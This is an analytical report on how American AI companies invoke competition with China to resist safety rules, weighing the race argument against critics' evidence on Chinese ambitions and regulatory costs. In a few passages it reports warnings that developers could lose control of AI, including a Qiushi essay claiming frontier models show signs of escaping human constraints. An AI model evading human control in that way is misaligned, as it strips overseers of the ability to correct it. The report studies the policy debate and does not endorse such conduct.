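# How AI companies use competition with China and government backing against their critics

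## The argument and the companies that use it

The race argument is the claim that safety rules or delays would let China overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) and so harm American national security. Since 2024, leading American AI companies have relied heavily on this argument when lawmakers, campaigners or their own employees ask for tighter limits on AI. Over the same period, many of these companies have built closer ties with the US government through defence contracts, public endorsements and favourable policy.

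The investor Marc Andreessen put the argument bluntly in an essay against safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the argument, quotes the line. Transformer is not neutral here, because its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic, one of the companies in the dispute.

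### Companies, critics and government

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which researchers founded after leaving OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Some of the loudest advocates of the race argument work at other companies in the industry. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies. Palantir and Scale AI sell to the military, and Nvidia designs the chips that the models run on.

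Some critics want AI development to slow down or stop. Others would settle for laws that require testing and disclosure, and some object mainly to military uses. In this report, "safety demands" covers all of these positions. The people who make these demands include employees, customers, academics, state legislators and members of Congress. A "pressure campaign" is their organised use of boycotts, protests or publicity to change a company's conduct.

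The White House sets AI policy, and Congress can write it into law. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology abroad. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, buys AI for the armed forces. State governments matter too, because several of the fights concern preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

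### The premises

People rarely state the race argument in full. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The United States and China are in a race to build the most capable AI.
2. The outcome of that race decides national security.
3. Safety rules slow the American side.
4. So safety demands harm national security.

Whether there is a race is mostly a question of fact, which can be checked by looking at what Beijing funds, what Chinese companies release and how well their models perform. But people disagree about what winning means. For many in Washington, it has meant reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Transformer points out that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, described victory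 as a world that runs on American technology. A mandatory safety test might set a company back badly in one of these races and hardly matter in another.

The claim that the outcome of the competition with China decides national security combines a forecast and a judgement. The forecast is that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead, or will gain something decisive before the other side catches up. The judgement is about how much a Chinese lead should worry Americans compared with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI or developers losing control of it. Better data would help with the forecast but would not settle how to rank the dangers.

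The claim that safety rules slow American companies is testable but very vague, so it has to be checked separately for each rule. A duty to publish test results and a six-month ban on training new models are both safety rules, but nobody would expect them to cause the same delay.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because a rule can slow a company down and still leave the country safer. It follows only if the delay reduces security more than the rule improves it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes this missing step explicit in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which identifies three assumptions behind the case for deregulation. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of speed produces a lasting advantage. The confusingly named "low drag" assumption is that rules cause enough delay to matter and that removing them speeds companies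 up significantly. The "net security benefit" assumption is that arriving first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away. Abiri argues that all three fail. Whether or not they do, the case for deregulation depends mostly on the last, which requires weighing risks and cannot be settled by benchmark scores alone.

People can also believe firmly in the race and reject the conclusion, since the same belief is used to support opposing policies. Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily, and argues for tighter export controls on that basis. Nvidia also accepts the rivalry but calls those controls "misguided" because, it argues, America wins by selling its technology to the world. Abiri finds a similar split in Congress, where Republicans warn against overregulation and Democrats reply that well-designed guardrails would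 help the United States lead.

### Securitization and national champions

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for recasting an ordinary policy question as a matter of survival. Ole Wæver coined the term in the 1990s and developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, an actor with some authority declares that a threat endangers something people value, and asks an audience to accept measures that normal politics would not allow. If the audience agrees, the actor can set aside the usual debate and rules.

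In the race argument, the actor is typically a chief executive or a senior official. The threat is Chinese dominance in AI, the thing in danger is the United States or the "free world", and the audience is Congress, the White House or the voters. The exceptional measure can be extra spending or an exemption from rules.

Securitization succeeds or fails depending on whether the audience accepts the claim, not on whether the claim is true. Securitization theorists like to compare terrorism with traffic. Between 1994 and 2004, terrorist attacks killed an average of about 5,300 people a year worldwide, while road accidents killed around 150,000 a year in 56 countries alone, yet governments treated only terrorism as an emergency. But governments securitize real threats as well as imaginary ones, so a critic who shows that a company has securitized AI still has to show that the company is wrong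 about China.

A national champion is a private company that a government favours and protects because it treats the company's success as the nation's own. According to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), governments usually do this by giving the company state aid, encouraging it to merge with domestic rivals or resisting a foreign takeover. Governments pursuing industrial policy more broadly also use procurement, cheap credit and exemptions from antitrust law.

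Airbus is the standard success story for government backing. American manufacturers dominated the passenger jet market in the 1960s, and European governments thought a civilian aircraft industry essential to their sovereignty. In 1967 France, Britain and West Germany agreed to pay the entire cost of developing a European airliner. According to *How Airbus took off* (Works in Progress, 2025), the consortium struggled for years to find buyers, and won its first American customer in 1977 by leasing Eastern Airlines four aircraft for one dollar. An ordinary private company could hardly have offered those terms. Airbus became profitable in the mid-1990s and had passed Boeing in revenue by 2019.

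Most attempts to create champions go worse. Unidata, a European computer consortium formed in 1973 to rival IBM, collapsed within two years, and the Franco-German search engine Quaero never became a serious competitor to Google. The OECD secretariat concluded that the main assumptions behind the policy were either weak or supported by mixed evidence at best. Works in Progress adds that governments do better at backing companies in established industries where technology moves slowly. AI is a newer industry, and its technology moves quickly.

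The frontier developers do not fit the model well. Washington did not create them, they compete fiercely with one another, and private investors supply most of their money. But like Airbus, they claim to stand for the nation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of a race turns commercial AI systems and their makers into "strategic national assets". A company with that status can answer its critics by appealing to the national interest, an argument that makers of ordinary software lack.

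### From Beijing's plan to ChatGPT

American alarm about Chinese AI took hold in 2017. That July, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national plan to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and ties it to national defence.

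Americans therefore had reason to see a rival in the State Council's plan. But in the same plan, the State Council admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it discussed economic growth and an ageing population at length. It also called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, with the first AI laws and a capacity for security assessments in place by 2025. The State Council evidently expected to pursue leadership and regulation together, so the plan is poor support for the idea that a country must choose between them.

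In 2017, according to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

Zuckerberg made the argument in the Senate on April 10, 2018. Facebook was in trouble because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on its users. Senator Bill Nelson put the number affected at 87 million, according to the hearing record from US Congress. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what sort of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg's reply, quoted in VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems*, was milder than its later reputation. He agreed that companies should obtain special consent for face recognition, but said they still needed room to innovate,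 "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Zuckerberg's private notes for the hearing, which a photographer captured, were blunter. On a possible break-up of Facebook, they read: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." The industry soon made this national-champion argument in public. In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of new antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to.

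The Biden administration was not persuaded. In its July 2021 order on competition, it had already rejected the idea that the US should tolerate domestic monopolies to counter foreign ones. China was also toughening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, which weakened the claim that Chinese companies faced no such scrutiny.

The argument had more success when it came with a request for money and export controls. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members. The commission published its final report in March 2021. The central warning in its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete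 in the AI era." The commissioners wanted more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these requests involved loosening a safety rule. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive leadership continued its work through a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

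In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips for China. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and officials began to take AGI much more seriously. Transformer describes three ideas that spread through Washington together: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People then began to use competition with China as an argument against safety rules. In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI posed grave near-term threats to national security, but also that a pause would hand power to adversaries. By then people had made the same argument against privacy rules, antitrust bills and a halt to AI development. An argument used against so many policies deserves some suspicion, though a real competitor would also be relevant to more than one policy.

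### Outline of events, 2024 to 2026

Abiri and Transformer document most of this sequence.

- 2024: Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz bankrolled their website.
- 2024: Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published widely read essays urging democracies to stay ahead of China.
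- January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model.
- February 2025: Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris.
- March 2025: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent the White House their proposals for a national AI plan, all three appealing to national security.
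- May 2025: The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance".
- August 2025: OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), which raised over $100 million.
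- Early 2026: The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence work, and consumers organised a boycott of ChatGPT.
- March 2026: China released a five-year plan with a cautious promise to "explore development paths" for general AI.
- Spring 2026: Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI regulation alongside Chinese scientists, while The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.
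- Spring 2026: With midterm elections approaching, Meta had two super PACs of its own, one to shape AI policy in California and one to back state candidates who share its positions.

### Two questions

Whether the race argument is true is a separate question from whether it protects the companies that use it, although the same people tend to argue about both. Its truth depends on Chinese capabilities, the cost of particular rules and the security value of a lead. To find out whether it protects companies, we have to look at what lawmakers, customers, employees and officials do after they hear it. The Biden administration would have rejected Zuckerberg's warning about a break-up even if he had been right. Anthropic could be right about the need to stay ahead of China, but the Pentagon still blacklisted it.

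## The case that safety rules would let China win

OpenAI made the fullest corporate version of the race argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. In a fifteen-page submission, OpenAI (2025) asked the government for five things and tied each to competition with China. The submission uses "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 19 times, "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) 12 times, and "China" or "Chinese" five times, and it names the Chinese company DeepSeek eight times. "Safety" appears three times, once in the name of a government institute.

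OpenAI began by arguing that America still led in AI but that its lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It argued that China could direct energy, data, talent and money into AI by command, and could press poorer countries that wanted its infrastructure funds to adopt Chinese models. American companies, it said, had to obey American laws that Chinese companies could ignore.

### OpenAI's five requests

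The first request bears most on safety. OpenAI wanted Washington to shield AI companies from state laws, and noted that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. In return, companies could volunteer to share what they knew about risks with the Commerce Department and to test models at secure federal sites. OpenAI named SB 1047, the California testing bill, as the kind of law it wanted Washington to override. The link to China is that California can fine a company in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou, so a state safety law slows down only American companies.

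OpenAI made the same argument about copyright, in much stronger language. It wanted the government to protect the right to train models on copyrighted work under the doctrine of fair use. It argued that Chinese developers would use the material whatever American courts decided, so a ban would handicap American companies and do little for authors. If Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It did not estimate how much worse its models would be without the disputed material.

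OpenAI wanted to keep advanced chips from China and let almost every other country buy more. It proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's export controls, but moving many more countries into the top tier and removing the caps on how much computing power they could buy. China and a few countries aligned with it would stay in the bottom tier, and allies would coordinate bans on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

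Fourth, OpenAI asked for help building data centres and power supplies, including tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits. It also suggested a national security waiver from environmental review. It warned that investors had hundreds of billions of dollars ready to spend, and that without quick action the money would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP".

Finally, OpenAI wanted the government to buy more AI. Federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent, while China was pursuing ambitious targets for using AI in its public administration and military. OpenAI also proposed that the government pay for custom models trained on classified data.

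Some of these links to China are stronger than others. State laws and copyright rules do put a company at a disadvantage if they don't bind its competitor. Slow permits are a real obstacle too (OpenAI says a transmission line can take ten years or more), but safety campaigners did not cause them. Only the request about state laws concerns safety rules, and even there OpenAI accepted that the federal government should help develop standards for evaluating frontier models. It objected to making companies take part and to letting each state write its own standards.

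### Why losing would be worse

The argument also depends on the claim that Chinese leadership in AI would be much worse than the risks that safety rules are meant to reduce. Altman gave a reason to think so in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 op-ed for The Washington Post. He wrote that the world could have either AI that the United States and its allies develop and share widely, or AI that authoritarian governments use to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. He said that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would spy on their own citizens in new ways, build better cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data.

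The strongest part of the case can persuade people who take AI risk seriously. If powerful AI is dangerous, it is surely more dangerous in a country where no free press, independent court or opposition party can check how the government uses it. If American companies halted and Chinese developers carried on, the danger would remain, and the most advanced systems would belong to companies that American inspectors could not visit.

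In the op-ed, Altman called for dialogue with China and for new international bodies, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. He did not conclude that safety rules should be dropped. OpenAI's submission to the White House eight months later omitted the proposals for dialogue and international bodies.

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that China wanted AI for controlling its population and would export that approach to other countries. He wanted American companies to push AI into the economy and society as fast as they could, without waiting for governments to address the dangers that safety advocates described.

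### Two ideas of winning

Two ideas of victory run through the race argument.

In one version of the argument, whoever first builds vastly superior AI gains lasting dominance, because AI systems will help design their successors and a lead of a few months could widen until nobody can catch up. The leader could then use its advantage to build better weapons or break into its rivals' networks at will. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put this starkly in September 2026 at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart. If China were to pull away on AI, he said, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

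In the other version, winning means that the world runs on American technology. The comparison is with operating systems or telephone networks, where customers who have built on one supplier's equipment find it expensive to switch. In its submission, OpenAI calls this "winning diffusion." It uses a sales term, "total addressable market," for the entire world minus China and its few allies, and says the government's job is to win over as much of that market as possible.

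At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", the committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, argued that America had come to dominate the internet because Washington regulated it lightly while Europe did not, and that it should beat China in the same way. When Cruz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about requiring government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the committee that the contest would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

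The White House has also treated AI competition both as a contest that somebody wins for good and as a long commercial rivalry. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement in which President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) likewise describes a policy that treats AI dominance as the foundation of national security. All this sounds like the first view, but many of the plan's more than 90 proposed actions would suit the second better. The law firm Katten lists exports first among the key policies, with the Commerce and State Departments helping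 industry to sell American AI abroad. When OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again in October, it welcomed the plan for recognising that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

The two versions imply different policies. If the first country to build vastly superior AI wins permanently, then chips are close to being weapons, and the government should keep them from China even if American companies lose many sales. It should probably also stop companies from publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone in Beijing could download them. If winning instead means that the world runs on American technology, freely available American models help, because developers everywhere will build on them. OpenAI made that point about countries in its top tier. Nvidia's case for selling chips more freely also makes sense on this view, but very little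 sense on the first.

The harm safety rules could do also depends on whether the race will have a permanent winner. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and a licensing office takes three months to approve each new generation of models before training can begin. If Chinese companies face no such wait, the lead is gone after three generations. Someone who expects a permanent winner would see that as a catastrophe. It would matter much less to a supplier competing for customers, because sales also depend on price, reliability and trust, and a hospital or a foreign ministry might prefer a model that an outside body has tested.

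The winner-takes-all version of the argument makes delay look more dangerous than the other version does, but it also gives a stronger reason to develop AI carefully. AI powerful enough to give one country permanent dominance would be extremely dangerous to that country too if its developers could not control it.

Advocates of the race argument often warn of permanent Chinese dominance, as one version of the argument does, but then ask for the other version's policies, such as help with exports and permits. Faster permits might serve the goals of both versions, but selling chips more widely is an odd way to prevent permanent defeat.

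### Officials turn the argument on the companies

On September 11, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. Officials answered with the argument that the industry had been making for years. Two days later, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, pointed out that the request Trump rejected came from companies that build many of the models America is racing with. Trump said "we can put guardrails", but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen.

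The next day, September 14, Trump again dismissed the calls for regulation, as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported. He claimed on Truth Social that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

House Speaker Mike Johnson relied more heavily on the argument about China. When asked about regulating AI development on September 13, he told CNN that "China will overlap us", according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". But Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also reports him saying that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to.

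Bessent took the same position. In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In late September he said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", and that the government would not give them a "liability shield" by taking over responsibility for what they built. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him complaining that such a shield would be good business for the companies and bad business for the American people. On October 2 he told Axios that "they should slow down" and compared the companies to the fictional serial killer Hannibal Lecter asking someone to stop him.

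These positions are hard to reconcile. If nothing else matters once China pulls ahead, a voluntary slowdown by the leading American companies is about as dangerous as a compulsory one, and Bessent should have been urging them to keep going. One defence is that companies can reverse their own decision within a day, whereas Congress might take years to repeal a law. Bessent may also have thought the chief executives were bluffing. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Trump and his allies considered the warnings overblown or self-serving. Sacks made the second charge later in the autumn, when he called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. This objection is separate from the race argument and could be correct even if China had no AI companies.

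Bessent also gave Axios a milder reason for staying ahead. He said that the United States would have less leverage in negotiations with China if it lost the lead, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Bessent said the US government would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments could compare how they test advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that neither side had committed to slowing development.

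### Which safety demands the argument counts against

The race argument is strongest against a halt that binds only American companies, because the halt is meant to slow them down and China would gain if its own developers carried on. An agreement that both countries could verify would slow both sides. The race argument gives a reason to doubt that Beijing would sign or comply with such an agreement, but it doesn't justify refusing one that worked.

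Under a licensing rule, a company would need permission before it trains or releases a model, so an official could delay the model for a period the company cannot know in advance. The strength of this objection depends on how the licence is designed. A regulator with a thirty-day deadline and a narrow list of dangers to check would delay companies far less than one that could ask for more evidence indefinitely. Compulsory testing without a power to block release would delay them even less, especially if developers could run the tests while they continued other work.

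Liability is a more awkward case for proponents of this argument. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for "liability protections", including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, to keep America competitive. Bessent was at least as worried about China, but he refused to relieve the companies of responsibility.

The argument is very weak against disclosure rules. A company that must publish its safety policy or report a serious incident needs some staff time, but it does not have to stop training models. Publishing technical secrets could help China, but a law can let companies report those confidentially to the government. OpenAI's complaint about hundreds of differing state bills is fairer, since even small duties add up when they conflict, but that is a reason to have one national disclosure rule.

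Johnson seems to have seen the difference. On the day he rejected a moratorium, he also said that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers. On September 29, after Trump met industry leaders at the White House, Johnson announced that they had signed an accord committing them to strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), the statement his office published, he said that safety and innovation "are not mutually exclusive pursuits". The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them may face no penalty. But if companies can volunteer for external review and still beat China, the race with China is not by itself a reason to oppose a law requiring that review.

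Protecting whistleblowers has even less to do with the race with China. A law that forbids a company to fire an engineer for reporting a danger does not delay any model. The closest thing to a national security objection is that an employee might leak secrets that China could use, and a law can address that by protecting reports to designated officials but not leaks to the public.

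## The case that the race story serves company interests

Most critics of the race argument accept that the United States and China compete over AI. They object to the story American companies tell about that competition, in which China is racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the winner takes everything, and American safety rules help Beijing. The critics think this story is mostly wrong and that the companies telling it gain contracts, subsidies and freedom from regulation. If the critics are right, Washington is giving up protection against real dangers to win a race that China has hardly entered.

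### The same argument against different rules

In 2019 the AI Now Institute warned that technology companies and the defence establishment were using talk of a race to resist calls for slower development. By early 2023 it had found them using the same talk to oppose antitrust bills and privacy laws and to argue for public funding of AI.

On antitrust, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that Americans also worried about the size and power of Chinese companies, and that "these companies are not going to be broken up". The industry lobby's 2021 paper went through the House antitrust bills one by one, objecting, for example, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not foreign rivals. OpenAI later made the same complaint about state AI laws.

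In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hurt American companies in "a global race with China". The AI Now Institute replied that China is a bad example of a country without privacy rules. Its government spies on its citizens, but it has also passed a growing body of law on what companies may do with personal data. The institute cites these laws as evidence that Chinese companies can't do whatever they like with data, without claiming that the laws are adequate or well enforced.

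The institute's evidence predates the main fights over AI safety bills. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that by the time of those fights, Meta had spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a lobby group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". It also reports Andreessen saying that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Andreessen is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness, but Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer something similar, saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

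In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this kind of influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach used thematic analysis, grouping short passages by the ideas about AI they expressed. Industry witnesses and senators both kept returning to three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies advance the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last one "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh worries about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, feared that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted American AI to strengthen open societies.

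Leach concludes that senators took these ideas up from industry, but the study cannot show who persuaded whom. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Leach also calls the witnesses overwhelmingly representatives of industry, yet classes only eight of the 21 simply as "tech industry". The rest include academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a call for a six-month pause.

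Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia, reversed the usual comparison at the hearings by warning senators not to copy China's "state-driven" regulation. Lobbyists for lighter rules have thus argued both that China regulates too little for fair competition and that it regulates too much to imitate.

### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri is less interested in who gains from the argument than in whether it would work. Abiri grants, for the sake of argument, that the race exists and asks what a country would get by dropping its safety rules. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice." It starts from the belief that each month of extra speed matters more to national security than any danger a rule could prevent. A government that believes this will postpone or weaken its rules until its companies have a lead that nobody can close. It can then use that lead to set rules for everyone.

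The plan fails if the lead does not last, and Abiri thinks it won't. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri gives several reasons: training gets cheaper every year, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next.

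These figures pose problems for both sides. A company can just as easily cite a narrow gap as proof that America must not delay, as OpenAI did in 2025. Abiri answers that a lead of a few months is not worth much, but that depends on what someone could do with those months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the winner-takes-all view the "dominance doctrine". Its followers think that even a small lead could become permanent once AI takes over AI research. Past benchmark scores cannot rule this out, because they predict a break from past trends.

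Abiri also disputes that safety rules slow companies down much, drawing partly on evidence from other industries. After Congress reformed drug approval in 1992, the median review of a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. But a ten-month wait would still alarm an AI company with a nine-month lead.

The evidence from China is more relevant, but it is mixed. Since 2023 China has required security assessments of generative AI before companies offer it to the public, so Chinese developers do work under rules. Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, and elsewhere that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Both can be true, since regulators get faster with practice. But the Baidu case shows that a safety rule can delay a product by half a year, which is what race advocates fear.

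Abiri's last objection is that a country without safety rules would be less secure even if it stayed ahead. In the near term, it would face more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, AI models might help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually developers might lose control of their own systems. A lead would not protect the country from these dangers, and rivals could soon steal or copy its systems. The argument is strongest against people who want democracies to build powerful AI first so that it will be safe, because intruders could steal the technology if the first company to build it has poor security.

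When two governments reason in this way, each uses the other's haste to justify its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* takes its title from this pattern, and Abiri therefore does not regard Chinese competition as an American invention. Abiri finds a similar but narrower bargain in Beijing. China's 2023 rules for generative AI kept strict controls on content but dropped a plan to license every service in advance. Reuters linked the softer rules to Beijing's wish to support the industry.

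### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has attacked the premise of the race more directly. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), he and a colleague warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They still thought then that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

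By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, in a paper called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Transformer summarises the fiction as the belief that the two countries are racing toward a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one of them could dominate all others. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers this belief dangerous because people who hold it may start the race they fear. However, he calls it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with the companies largely about what China is doing now.

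*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 working paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu and two co-authors, describes technology companies as "power brokers" who used the race to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the paper and sets out its evidence on China.

Much of that evidence comes from Chinese policy documents. The AI+ Initiative, which never mentions AGI, resembles China's Internet+ plan of 2015. Beijing hopes mostly to use it to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI only in a cautious promise to explore it. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state programme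 to build AGI.

The spending figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Abiri cites private AI investment in 2024 of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. The private investment figures exclude government money, so they do not disprove Wang's claim, but the Chinese government would have had to spend an enormous amount for it to be true of AI as a whole.

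Low spending does not prove a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with plenty of factories and data. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so relying on computing power alone would make little sense for them. China might behave in much the same way if it wanted to race but lacked the means, and its priorities could change if its companies had more chips.

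The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. But Chinese developers don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to it and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

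The Communist Party also treats AI as more than another kind of electricity. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and that China must master high-end chips. Abiri notes that the computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in *People's Daily*, called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That essay makes it hard to maintain that superintelligence is only an American obsession. But it described superintelligence as a danger, which is some evidence against the idea that Beijing would never accept limits.

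The most defensible reading is that China is competing hard for leadership in AI but has not begun a crash programme to build superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) did not think a race to AGI was under way, although they noted that some people believed it had started. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes roughly the same view, saying that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That judgement is tentative because Beijing makes its decisions in private and outsiders have to infer its intentions from speeches and rules.

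Chinese companies could also catch up without any such programme. DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, though the company reported spending only about $6 million on training (its full development costs were probably much higher). So Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right about Beijing's aims even if American companies are also right that a Chinese competitor is close behind them.

### Profit and belief

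A company can profit from a true claim. A vaccine maker earns more when people fear an epidemic, but the epidemic may still be real. AI companies' interest in the race story does not by itself show whether the story is true, but it is a good reason to check the story against evidence from people who do not share that interest.

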